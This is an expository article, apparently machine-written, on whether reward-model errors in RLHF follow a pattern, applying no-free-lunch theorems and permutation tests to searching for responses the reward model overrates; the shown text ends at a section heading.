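# Are learned reward-model errors invariant under permutation of inputs?

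## Reward models, their errors and what permuting the inputs means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a number, how highly people would rate the response. AI developers train reward models because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and training a language model requires far more of them than people could supply. The whole procedure, from collecting human ratings to training the language model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sometimes a reward model is wrong and gives a high number to a response that a person would call poor, or a low number to a good one.

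Much of the worry about reward models depends on which responses they misjudge. The mistakes might cluster on responses of a recognizable kind, or they might follow no pattern, so that knowing a response's length, tone and subject would not help predict whether the model has misjudged it. If there is no pattern, the no-free-lunch theorem from optimization theory implies that, on average, no method of searching for the mistakes beats trying responses at random.

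### From comparisons to scores

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the simplest form of RLHF into four steps. First, human annotators rank a language model's outputs. Second, the developer merges the rankings where several people have judged the same output. Third, the developer trains a reward model on the result. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that outputs the reward model scores highly become more likely.

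The rankings usually come as pairs. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better, which is easier than writing an ideal answer. To build the reward model, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe, developers often take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and put in its place one that returns a single number. Call that number U. The Bradley-Terry formula links scores to choices:

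P(A beats B) = σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any gap in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. In the simplest version, the language model represents each prompt and response as a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B), the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, and training amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' numbers.

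Developers then use the scores to get better responses. The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the language model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning gradually changes the language model to raise the expected score. Its objective usually subtracts a penalty for moving far from the original model, with distance measured by the KL divergence. This is the average, over responses from the optimized distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its original probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

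For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 nats for n = 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression, which earlier work had treated as the exact value, is only an upper bound. The bound is close when each response is so improbable that the n draws rarely repeat. For a model with just two equally likely outputs, the divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is.

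Reinforcement learning can reach a higher KL divergence than best-of-n. In work on tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to get there. But KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning needs much more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement.

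### What counts as an error

Optimizing for a higher reward-model score does not always improve the response. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As the number of sampled answers (n) increases, the score of the selected answer keeps rising, but accuracy peaks and then declines.

Let V be the true judgment, the score a response would get from the human judgment that the reward model imitates. The error is e = U − V. An exploit is a response with high U and low V, so its error is large and positive. Not every response with a large positive error is an exploit, because an excellent response with an inflated score is still excellent, and a dreadful one whose score rises only to mediocre will not be selected.

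The subtraction is ambiguous because U has no natural zero. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change any predicted choice or best-of-n selection. Preference data therefore determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and the errors include that arbitrary constant. It cancels when comparing two errors on the same prompt, but an error of 3 on a poem can't be compared directly with an error of 1 on a tax question.

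The constant does matter when selecting responses across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, split the error into a part within prompts and a part between them, and trained reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At the larger of their two model sizes, the version without the target was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%. But when the models were used to select the best 30% of a pool spanning many prompts, that version's picks had human ratings 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. A search for exploits on one prompt is affected only by the within-prompt part, so the question of pattern applies to that part.

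A difference in units can also look like error. If U is exactly 2V, the reward model ranks every response correctly, yet e equals V, so the "errors" grow with quality only because the scales differ. Gao and colleagues dealt with this problem by shifting each reward model so that the original language model's responses averaged zero, and by rescaling the scores so that the predicted probabilities fitted a validation set of labels. Best-of-n does not need the rescaling because it depends on scores only through their ranks within a prompt, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?*. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is sensitive to scale. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty's weight by it.

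What counts as an error also depends on whose judgment V is. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge, supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or have some authority to decide as representatives of the public. Designers can overrule any label they dislike if annotators only extend their views, but a label given with authority carries weight even when the designers disagree.

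What counts as an error also depends on whether V represents what annotators pick or what they would pick on reflection. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) defines "deliberative reward" as the evaluation wanted from a person who has processed all the relevant information, and models actual labels as the product of limited attention. A hurried annotator checks fluency and format and may miss a buried mistake. If annotators also favor familiar formats, a Bradley-Terry model can include that preference in its scores and fit the data perfectly. The model then reproduces V accurately if V represents the annotators' actual choices, and the annotators' own mistakes count as error only if V represents their considered judgment.

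These mistakes are too large to ignore. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent annotators from preference data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was also biased in one direction, so it would not simply average out. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. Its output was V by construction, so the measurements were free of annotator mistakes, but they also don't show the effect of those mistakes.

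### Four responses and one error

The prompt "Why does bread dough rise?" might have four responses, named Brief, Recipe, Full and Padded. If the reward model scores three of them correctly and overrates the other by 3, the errors are 0, 0, 0 and 3. A permutation of inputs reassigns these four values to different responses. Only the errors and the resulting scores U change, while the responses keep their texts, lengths and true judgments.

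Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, but swapping one 0 with another changes nothing, so only four orderings are distinct. The table shows what each would mean, using invented figures for length and quality.

| Response with the error of 3 | Words | V | U | Chance under invariance | Chance if the longest always gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 20 | 2 | 5 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Recipe | 60 | 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 0 |
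| Full | 120 | 3 | 6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Padded | 300 | 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The response that gets the error wins, because no other response scores above 3. If that response is Full, the error does no harm, because Full was already the best response. If it is Recipe or Padded, the reward model picks one of the two worst responses, which is an exploit.

A probability distribution over error functions is permutation-invariant if no permutation of inputs changes it. Statisticians call such a distribution exchangeable. Here, each placement must have a probability of 1/4. The last column breaks this rule completely, but a milder tilt, such as 40% for Padded and 20% for each of the others, also breaks it. Length and flattery could realistically cause such a tilt. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies both, among other biases of preference models.

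Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, use an example with the same structure, in which one of four inputs has the value 1 and the rest have 0. The four possible placements share a histogram, the count of how many inputs receive each value. They also form a set that is closed under permutation, meaning that it contains every reshuffling of its members. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, state the invariance condition as a requirement that functions with the same histogram be equally probable. This doesn't restrict the relative probabilities of functions with different histograms, so an invariant distribution can make a single error of 3 far more likely than four such errors.

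Errors can also depend on one another and still be invariant. The simplest invariant case is independent noise with the same distribution on every response, and Gao and colleagues discuss a toy model of this kind. In the bread example, the errors are dependent because learning that Brief has an error of 0 raises the chance for each remaining response from 1/4 to 1/3. The chance rises equally for all three, so this gives no reason to look at one before another.

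Two other operations sound similar. The first is swapping the order of two answers shown to a language model that compares them in one reading. These models' verdicts often depend on the order. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama3-8B failed to reverse its verdict after a swap on 76.2% of answer pairs, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%. The effect can favor one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), position affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of them it favored the later answer. A reward model of the kind described here scores each response separately, so there is no order to swap.

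Shuffling the words or sentences within an answer is a different kind of permutation because it produces a new text. In *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), shuffling the sentences of essays changed the scores from automatic essay scorers by only 2% to 10%. Those scorers therefore depend little on the order of ideas, but this has no bearing on whether their errors follow a pattern across different essays.

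### Before looking

A finished reward model has one error function. If its errors on Brief, Recipe, Full and Padded are 0, 0, 0 and 3, the error of 3 is on Padded, and there are no longer any probabilities to compare across responses. A single function stays the same under every permutation of its inputs only if it is constant, so one particular model's errors are invariant in that sense only if it misjudges every response by the same amount.

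Permutation invariance is most usefully treated as a property of a probability distribution over functions. Everitt and colleagues describe a setting in which a function is drawn from such a distribution and a searcher tries inputs without knowing which function was drawn. For reward models, the distribution expresses what one may assume about where the errors are before checking any response against true judgment. It can also be read as a frequency over the many reward models that a training procedure would produce from different samples of data. Finished models still provide evidence about the distribution, much as tosses provide evidence about a coin.

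Blind search means trying responses without using any knowledge of where the reward model errs. Best-of-n searches blindly, because the language model produces responses at its ordinary rates and the scores are used only to choose which one to keep. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit therefore depends on the exploit's probability under the original model and on the number of draws. An exploit that occurs on average once in 10,000 responses has about a 0.6% chance of appearing among 64 draws and about a 63% chance among 10,000.

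Directed search uses gradients, past scores or prior knowledge to choose what to try next. Reinforcement learning is directed, because the scores of earlier responses change which responses the language model produces later. A list fixed in advance can also be directed, for example if whoever wrote it put the longest responses first because they suspected that reward models overrate long ones.

If the errors are permutation-invariant, checking the four bread responses in any order without repeats takes an average of 2.5 tries to find the error of 3. If the error always falls on the longest response, someone who knows this can find it in one try, even among a billion responses.

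## The exact condition under which no search method beats another

When the errors are permutation-invariant, every order of checking the four bread responses takes 2.5 tries on average. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this result to search spaces of any finite size, to any goal that depends only on the values found, and to methods that use earlier results to choose what to check next. They also show that all search methods perform equally if and only if the distribution over functions is permutation-invariant.

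### The setting

The theorems concern a finite set of inputs X, a finite set of values Y and a function f that gives each input one value. For a reward model, the inputs are the possible responses to one prompt and f is the error function e. Both sets are finite in practice because responses have a maximum length and computers store scores to limited precision, but they can still be enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens.

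A search algorithm picks an input, obtains the value of f there, and uses all the inputs and values so far to pick the next input. It never tries an input twice. Researchers call such an algorithm "black-box" because its only information about f is the values at the inputs it has tried. A performance measure turns the sequence of values into a number, such as the highest value in the first 100 tries or the number of tries before a value passes some threshold. The measure can't depend on which inputs produced the values.

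These restrictions exclude less than they seem to. Igel explains in *No Free Lunch Theorems* that adding a look-up table of past tries turns a method that repeats itself into one that doesn't. A randomized method is equivalent to choosing a deterministic method at random before the search starts, so if all deterministic methods perform equally, all randomized ones do too.

### From all functions to any distribution

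*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved the original theorem, which treats every possible function from X to Y as equally likely. For any two algorithms, any number of tries and any performance measure, the number of functions on which the measure equals a given value is the same for both algorithms. Their performance therefore has the same average and the same variance. If one algorithm does better on some class of functions, the other does correspondingly better on the rest. For example, a method that always moves toward lower values finds high ones as fast, on average, as a method that always moves toward higher ones.

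In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved a "sharpened" version of the theorem that applies to smaller sets of functions. If every function in a set is equally likely, all algorithms perform equally on that set if and only if it is closed under permutation. Such a set can be tiny, like the four placements of the error in the bread example. This makes it harder to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to practical search on the grounds that most of the functions in the original average look like random noise.

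*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) illustrates closure with the 16 functions from two bits to one bit. Each function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The table writes each function as its four values in that order and groups the functions by histogram. The last column gives the average number of tries needed to find a 1 when all functions in the row are equally likely.

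| Number of 1s | Functions | Chance of a 1 at each input | Average tries to find a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 0 | none to find |
| 1 | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 | 1/4 | 5/2 |
| 2 | 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101, 0011 | 1/2 | 5/3 |
| 3 | 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111 | 3/4 | 5/4 |
| 4 | 1111 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is closed under permutation, and so is any combination of complete rows. Adding 1100 to the row with one 1 breaks closure, because swapping the values at 01 and 10 turns 1100 into 1010, which is not in the set. If the five functions are equally likely, the input 00 has the value 1 in two of them and the input 11 in only one, so trying 00 first is better than trying 11 first.

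The sharpened theorem still requires all the functions in the set to be equally likely. Igel and Toussaint removed this requirement too, and Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold*, proved an equivalent result independently. Let p(f) be the probability of f, let c be the performance measure, and let v(f, m, a) be the sequence of values that algorithm a finds in m tries on f. Equal performance means that, for any algorithms a and b and any m, c and k,

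Σ p(f) · [c(v(f, m, a)) = k] = Σ p(f) · [c(v(f, m, b)) = k].

The sums run over all functions, and a bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Each side is the probability that its algorithm achieves performance k. By the theorem, the two sides are always equal if and only if p(f) = p(g) whenever f and g have the same histogram.

This condition is equivalent to permutation invariance. Permuting the inputs doesn't change how many inputs have each value, so it preserves the histogram. Conversely, if f and g have the same histogram, then for each value y, equally many inputs have that value under f and under g. Pairing off those inputs for every value gives a permutation that turns one function into the other. Therefore, all functions with the same histogram have the same probability exactly when permuting a function's inputs never changes its probability.

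### Why invariance makes every method equal

Streeter's proof uses the fact that, whatever a searcher has already found, every untried input is as likely as any other to have a given value. The proof can be given in four steps.

1. Suppose a searcher has tried some inputs, and let x and x′ be two that remain. Take any function that fits the record so far and has the value y at x. Swapping its values at x and x′ gives a function with the value y at x′. The new function also fits the record, because the swap affects only untried inputs.
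2. The swap preserves the histogram, so the two functions are equally probable. It also pairs every function that has y at x with exactly one that has y at x′. The two groups therefore have the same total probability, and the chance of finding y is the same at both inputs.
3. Suppose two searchers have found the same values in the same order, but at different inputs. Some permutation carries one list of inputs to the other without changing any probabilities. The chance that the next value is y is therefore the same for both searchers and depends only on the values found so far.
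4. All algorithms thus have the same chance of each value on the first try. After the same first value, they have the same chance of each value on the second, and so on. Multiplying these chances gives every algorithm the same probability of producing any particular sequence of values. Performance depends only on that sequence, so all algorithms perform equally.

As in the bread example, each result changes the chances for all the remaining inputs equally. For the six functions with two 1s, the chance of a 1 at each remaining input falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if the first value is a 1, and rises to 2/3 if it is a 0.

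Streeter illustrates how much invariance rules out with two families of inputs, each defined by a shared pattern. In samples of 1,000 from each family, the values average 0.7 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Anyone who assumes invariance has to treat this gap as an extreme coincidence and expect the same value from the next input in either family, whereas most people would expect a higher value from the first. If the two families were flattering and blunt responses, and the values were reward-model errors, then under invariance even 1,000 examples of each would not justify looking for the next exploit among the flattering ones.

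### Why any departure from invariance breaks the equality

To prove the converse, Igel and Toussaint start from two functions f and g that have the same histogram but different probabilities. Algorithm a tries the inputs in a fixed order. Algorithm b uses another fixed order, chosen so that it obtains from g the same sequence of values that a obtains from f. Such an order exists because a permutation of the inputs turns one function into the other. The performance measure is 1 if the complete sequence of values is this one and 0 otherwise. Algorithm a scores 1 only on f and algorithm b only on g, so their average scores are p(f) and p(g). Since these probabilities differ, the two algorithms do not perform equally.

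Neither algorithm responds to what it finds. Everitt and colleagues point out that whenever the condition fails, two lists fixed in advance are enough to produce a difference on some measure. The measure in the proof is artificial, since nobody wants a search to reproduce one exact sequence of errors. In simple cases, though, the searches also differ on an ordinary measure. If the error in the bread example has a 40% chance of being at Padded and a 20% chance of being at each other response, checking Padded first finds it in 2.2 tries on average, while checking Padded last takes 2.8.

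### How long the search takes

If all methods take equally long, the average time can be worked out from whichever method is easiest to analyze. Igel and Toussaint give the result for n targets among |X| inputs. When every placement of the targets is equally likely, the average number of tries needed to find the first one is

(|X| + 1)/(n + 1).

If a search tries the inputs in a fixed order, the n targets divide the other |X| − n inputs into n + 1 groups: those before the first target, those between successive targets and those after the last. Every placement of the targets is equally likely, so the groups have the same average size, (|X| − n)/(n + 1). The first target comes immediately after the first group, so adding 1 to that group's average size gives the formula.

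With one target among four inputs, the result is 5/2, which matches the 2.5 tries in the bread example. With 99 exploits among a million responses, it is 1,000,001/100, or about 10,000 tries. In a large space, the number of tries depends almost entirely on the fraction of responses that are exploits. If 1 response in 10,000 is an exploit, a search will take about 10,000 tries whether there are a million responses or a trillion.

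The formula also holds if the searcher draws responses from a language model that is much more likely to produce some than others, as long as repeats don't count as tries. This is because, under invariance, how likely the model is to produce a response is unrelated to whether that response is an exploit.

Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, checked the equality by brute force. Sroka ran all 24 orders of trying four inputs on all 16 functions with values 0 and 1, and counted the tries needed to find a 0. Every order needed 30 tries in total, which matches the formula. The function with four 0s takes 1 try, the four functions with three 0s take 5 altogether, the six with two take 10, and the four with one take 10. Sroka counted 4 tries for the function with no 0s, which brings the total from 26 to 30.

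The orders differed widely on individual functions. For example, when the only 0 was at the fourth input, orders that began with that input needed one try and orders that ended with it needed four.

### Why structured functions escape

Permutation invariance is a strict condition because it must hold however the inputs are rearranged, regardless of how similar they are. A permutation can swap the errors on two nearly identical answers, or the errors on a poem and a recipe. Any assumption that relates a function's values to the similarity of its inputs is therefore likely to conflict with invariance.

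Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, make this precise with a neighborhood relation, which specifies whether each pair of inputs are neighbors. The relation is non-trivial if some pairs of different inputs are neighbors and others are not. No non-trivial relation is preserved by every permutation, because some permutation maps two neighbors to two inputs that are not neighbors. The relation can ignore some properties of the inputs. For example, two responses could count as neighbors whenever their lengths differ by at most ten words.

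Defining which inputs are neighbors doesn't restrict a set of functions, since the functions can still take any values. The neighborhood relation conflicts with closure when the functions have to respect it in some way, such as through a limit on steepness, the largest difference in value between two neighbors. Let D be the largest difference between two values of a single function in the set, and suppose every function in the set has steepness below D. Take a function whose highest and lowest values differ by D, and permute its inputs so that those values fall on neighbors. The resulting function is too steep to belong to the set, so the set is not closed under permutation.

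The bread responses show how a searcher could use such a limit. In order of length, they are Brief, Recipe, Full and Padded. In this example, their errors are 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and responses next to each other in length can't have errors that differ by 3. That leaves 12 of the 24 possible orderings, which are assumed to be equally likely. Finding an error of 0 on Brief then rules out an error of 3 on Recipe and leaves a 1/2 chance for each of the two longer responses. Under invariance, each of the three would have a 1/3 chance. The best search starts at one end of the list and finds the error of 3 in 2 tries on average, a fifth fewer than the 2.5 needed under invariance, even though the limit rules out only the largest possible jump.

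Igel and Toussaint prove a similar result for local minima, meaning inputs whose neighbors all have higher values. Functions with the same histogram can have different numbers of local minima, so a set that excludes functions with the largest number its histograms allow is not closed under permutation. The theorem therefore does not apply if we assume only that the function has fewer local minima than its histogram allows.

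They also count the closed sets of functions. Every closed set consists of complete histogram classes, so there are 2^H − 1 non-empty closed sets, where H is the number of possible histograms. For functions from two bits to one bit, H is 5, which gives 31 closed sets out of 65,535 non-empty sets. For functions from three bits to one bit, 511 of roughly 10^77 sets are closed, a fraction of about 4 × 10^−75. The paper gives a figure far below 10^−170, which does not follow from its formula. As the number of inputs grows, the fraction approaches zero doubly exponentially.

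This count is weaker evidence than it looks. McDermott (2019) objects in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* that nobody draws a problem set at random from all possible sets. Any particular set, including one that matters in practice, has a negligible chance of being drawn. The same objection applies to Igel and Toussaint's result that a randomly chosen probability distribution almost never meets the condition. Reward-model errors come from a training process, and whether they are invariant depends on that process. The argument from neighborhoods is stronger because we can check its assumption, for example by testing whether similar responses tend to have similar errors.

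### Failing the condition does not identify a better method

It is tempting to conclude that if errors have a pattern, a clever search will beat a blind one. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that the non-uniformity of a distribution reveals nothing by itself about which algorithm to use. For any algorithm, the probability of achieving a given performance is a sum over all functions,

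Σ P(f) · D(f),

where P(f) is the probability of the function and D(f) is the probability that the algorithm achieves that performance on it. Mathematically this is an inner product, a measure of how well two lists of numbers line up. P describes the world and contains nothing about the algorithm, while D describes the algorithm and contains nothing about the world. An algorithm does well only if it gives good results on the functions that are in fact probable.

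Wolpert also proves that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged evenly over all possible distributions P. A method that does better than another under some distributions must therefore do correspondingly worse under others.

In the example where Padded has a 40% chance of the large error, a searcher who expects it in a long response needs 2.2 tries on average, and one who expects it in a short response may need 2.8. The second searcher is right that the errors aren't invariant, but does worse than someone who checks the responses in random order. To benefit from a pattern in the errors, a searcher has to know which responses are more likely to have the large error.

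Wolpert argues that learning this from past errors would also require an assumption. Cross-validation, a standard procedure in machine learning, chooses the prediction rule that does best on data held back from training. If all possible relationships between inputs and outputs are equally likely, choosing the rule that does worst is just as good for predicting new cases. Wolpert acknowledges that nobody disputes the assumption behind cross-validation, although it is very hard to state mathematically. For reward models, the corresponding assumption is that errors on some responses help predict errors on others. Under permutation invariance, known errors don't indicate which other responses are more likely to have errors.

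McDermott sees less of an obstacle because he thinks general-purpose search algorithms may already be specialized to the kinds of functions people care about, so their users don't have to justify an assumption for each new problem. This is a claim about which functions occur in practice, and the theorems neither support nor contradict it.

### How large the difference can be

If the condition fails, it follows only that at least two algorithms differ on at least one performance measure. Streeter states that his results do not show that any algorithm beats random search, or that algorithms differ on a measure people would use. Everitt and colleagues note that algorithms can perform equally on one fixed measure even when the set of functions is not closed under permutation.

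Even when one search method beats another, the difference may be small. Marshall and Hinton (2009) observe in *Beyond No Free Lunch* that if most algorithms perform alike on some set of problems, looking for a better one could be like looking for a needle in a haystack. Igel also concedes that the difference "may be negligible".

Everitt and colleagues studied a case where the condition fails badly but the guaranteed gain is small. They gave each function a probability that halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that produces it, so simple functions are much more probable than complicated ones. This breaks invariance because a function that is 1 at the first input and 0 elsewhere has a very short program, while moving the 1 to an arbitrary place among |X| inputs can require a program about log₂|X| bits long. Some search methods then do better than others, but under every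 method the average number of tries needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to |X|, because functions with a single hidden 1 are simple enough to keep a substantial share of the probability. This result doesn't rule out large savings, since the proven lower bound could be extremely low in practice (its constant is of the order of 2^−100 for an algorithm described in 100 bits).

Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved what Igel calls the Almost No Free Lunch theorem. For any search algorithm and any function on strings of n bits, there are very many functions that differ from the original on at most 2^(n/3) inputs and whose maximum the algorithm almost certainly misses in its first 2^(n/3) tries. With 30 bits, there are about a billion inputs. Each altered function differs from the original on at most 1,024 of them, yet the algorithm has at most about a 0.1% chance of finding its maximum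 in 1,024 tries. If reward-model errors are like this, they could follow a clear pattern across nearly all responses and still include a few severe exploits that the pattern does not help to find.

Sroka combined the 0-and-1 functions by adding and subtracting them, ran the 24 search orders on the results, and found groups of orders that did well on the same functions. Some orders reached the target sooner on the subtracted functions, and in simulations the effects of order persisted in larger spaces. Sroka calls these differences "violations" but accepts that the theorem holds overall. It must hold, because every order has the same average on a closed set with equal weights. The differences can only come from single functions, parts of a set or unequal weighting. They show that a choice of test problems can favor one method over another, but they are not counterexamples to the theorem.

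### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't cover searches that use information other than the values at inputs already tried. McDermott's example of such information is the function's gradient, the direction in which a small change of input raises the value fastest. Someone who has a reward model's parameters can calculate gradients of its score U or analyze the parameters in other ways, and the theorem doesn't limit how much this helps.

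Even without the parameters, a searcher often has extra information, because the score U is easy to compute even though finding the error on a response requires a human judgment. In the first version of the bread example, with a single error of 3, the response with the error always gets the highest score. Someone who scores all four responses and asks a person to judge only the top one will find the error at once, even though its placement is completely invariant. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to a search for errors only if each error stays hidden until the searcher tries that response. Here, the scores carry information about errors on responses that nobody has judged.

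The theorem also counts only evaluations and ignores computing time and memory. As Igel points out, an algorithm that goes through a list is equivalent under the theorem to one that runs a complicated simulation before each step. Ignoring computation is reasonable when evaluations take most of the effort, as when each one requires careful human judgment. It is less reasonable when a program scores millions of responses automatically, because the time spent choosing what to try can matter as much as the number of tries.

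Finally, the result depends on the ban on repeats. Marshall and Hinton show that a search with repeats is equivalent to a search without them in a larger space, where some inputs are copies that must have the same value as the original. A set of functions with this constraint isn't closed under permutation unless each function is constant, because a permutation could give a copy and its original different values. They also prove that a randomly chosen search without repeats does at least as well on average as one with them, whatever the distribution over functions, so they recommend random search without repeats as the benchmark for any other method.

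Copies matter in practice for text. If adding a space at the end of a response never changes the error, the two versions are copies in this sense, and the errors are not strictly invariant. A searcher can save effort by checking only one version, but this doesn't help it identify which kinds of response the reward model misjudges.

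## What permutation-invariant errors would predict

Even if the errors e are permutation-invariant, the score U = V + e is not, because V has plenty of structure. Answers that address the question tend to be better than answers that don't, and adding a comma rarely turns a good answer into a bad one. Someone who knows what people value in an answer can therefore find high-scoring responses much faster than by blind search.

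The same knowledge does not help us find large errors. If e is permutation-invariant with V held fixed, every unscored response is equally likely to have a large error, regardless of its quality. In the bread example, knowing that Full is the best of the four answers does not help us work out which answer has the error of 3.

Scores do carry information about errors, as in the bread example. If V and e are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of a score's excess over the mean is error. Sorting a million scored responses by U would therefore bring large errors toward the top. But this requires computing all million scores first, and under invariance there is no way to pick out a smaller set richer in large errors before scoring.

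Four predictions follow, and researchers can check each of them against measured errors.

### No feature correlates with error

Suppose a researcher knows the errors on N responses to one prompt and measures a feature of each response, such as length. Under invariance, the correlation r between feature and error is a random draw from the correlations that shuffling the errors would produce. *Analytic Formulas for the Sample Moments of the Sample Correlation over Permutations* (Jaffrey and Dushkoff, 2020) gives exact formulas for the moments of these shuffled correlations. The shuffled correlations have mean 0 and variance 1/(N − 1), whatever the feature values and errors are.

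To derive the variance, we rescale the feature values a and the errors b so that each list has mean 0 and variance 1. Then r = (1/N) Σ aᵢbᵢ, and r² is 1/N² times the sum of aᵢaⱼbᵢbⱼ over all pairs of responses i and j. Where i and j are the same response, the average of bᵢ² over all shuffles is 1, so these terms add up to N. Where they differ, the average of bᵢbⱼ is −1/(N − 1), because the errors sum to zero. The products aᵢaⱼ add up to −N for the same reason, so these terms contribute N/(N − 1). The total is N²/(N − 1), and dividing by N² gives a variance of 1/(N − 1).

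In the bread example, the correlation between error and length is −0.57 if the error of 3 is on Brief, −0.35 if it is on Recipe, −0.03 if it is on Full, and 0.94 if it is on Padded. These four correlations average 0, and their squares average 1/3.

With 400 responses, the standard deviation of r is 1/√399, or about 0.05. A correlation of 0.3 between length and error would then be about 6 standard deviations from zero. A normal variable exceeds its mean by that much about once in a billion draws.

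The shuffled correlations are only approximately normal, though, and the approximation can be poor that far out, especially if a few errors are enormous. A permutation test avoids the problem. The researcher shuffles the errors 999 times and calculates r each time. The p-value is the fraction of the 1,000 values, including the original, that are at least as high as the original, so it is 0.001 if the original is the highest. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) explains why such tests are exact at any sample size, crediting the result to Hoeffding (1952). Leaving ties aside, exactly 5% of a dataset's possible shuffles give a correlation in the top 5%. Under invariance the real data are equally likely to be any of those shuffles, so a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects invariance exactly 5% of the time.

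Very small samples can't provide strong evidence. Ritzwoller and colleagues recount the statistician Ronald Fisher's experiment with a colleague who claimed to be able to tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Eight cups, four of each kind, can be grouped in 70 ways, so even a perfect performance had a p-value of 1/70. The bread example has only four possible placements of the error, so finding it on the longest response gives a p-value of 1/4, even though the correlation is 0.94.

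The errors on each prompt include an arbitrary constant, so analyzing many prompts together requires subtracting each prompt's average and shuffling errors only among responses to the same prompt. With 100 prompts, 4 responses to each, and equal spread on every prompt, this raises the variance of r from 1/399 to 1/300, and a correlation of 0.3 is then 5.2 standard deviations from zero.

The researcher also has to choose the feature before looking at the errors, because among a thousand features, some will correlate with error by chance. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives an upper bound of σ√(2 log n) on the expected maximum of n normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The bound holds even if the variables depend on one another, as features such as length and number of headings do. With 400 responses and 1,000 features, the highest chance correlation should average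 no more than about 0.19, so a correlation of 0.3 would still stand out but one of 0.15 would not.

A correlation near zero does not establish invariance. Errors could be high for both very short and very long responses yet uncorrelated with length overall, or average zero at every length but vary more among long responses. The permutation test works with any statistic, so a researcher can repeat it with squared errors, for example. Ritzwoller and colleagues warn that permutation tests can mislead someone testing only whether two groups have the same mean, because a difference in spread can also lead to rejection. Invariance requires the whole distribution to be the same, so a rejection caused by unequal spread is correct here.

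### Good and bad responses have the same errors

With V held fixed, a response's quality is a feature like any other. Given the histogram of errors, every response has the same chance of each error value. If 1% of the errors are above 2, a brilliant answer and a terrible one each have a 1% chance of such an error. The error on a randomly drawn response is therefore independent of its quality.

V must be held fixed. Suppose a reward model always overrates the worst of four responses, and an observer doesn't know which one is worst. For this observer, the large error is equally likely to be on any of the four, so the errors are permutation-invariant even though they depend completely on quality. Requiring invariance with V held fixed rules this case out, because once the qualities are known, the large error must be on the worst response.

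To test the prediction, a researcher can group responses by their quality V and compare the average and spread of the error e across groups. Grouping by the score U instead would produce a false alarm, because U includes e and so correlates with it even under perfect invariance. The correlation is about 0.71 if V and e have equal variance.

The other mistake is to use the same human ratings both to measure quality and to calculate the error. If a rater is too generous to a response, its measured quality goes up and its measured error, U minus the rating, goes down by the same amount. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's true error are uncorrelated, that each has a variance of 1, and that ratings add independent noise with a variance of 0.25. Measured quality and measured error then have a correlation of −0.2, which with 400 responses is 4 standard deviations from zero. Using one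 set of raters to measure quality and a separate set to calculate errors solves the problem.

### Every method needs the same number of tries

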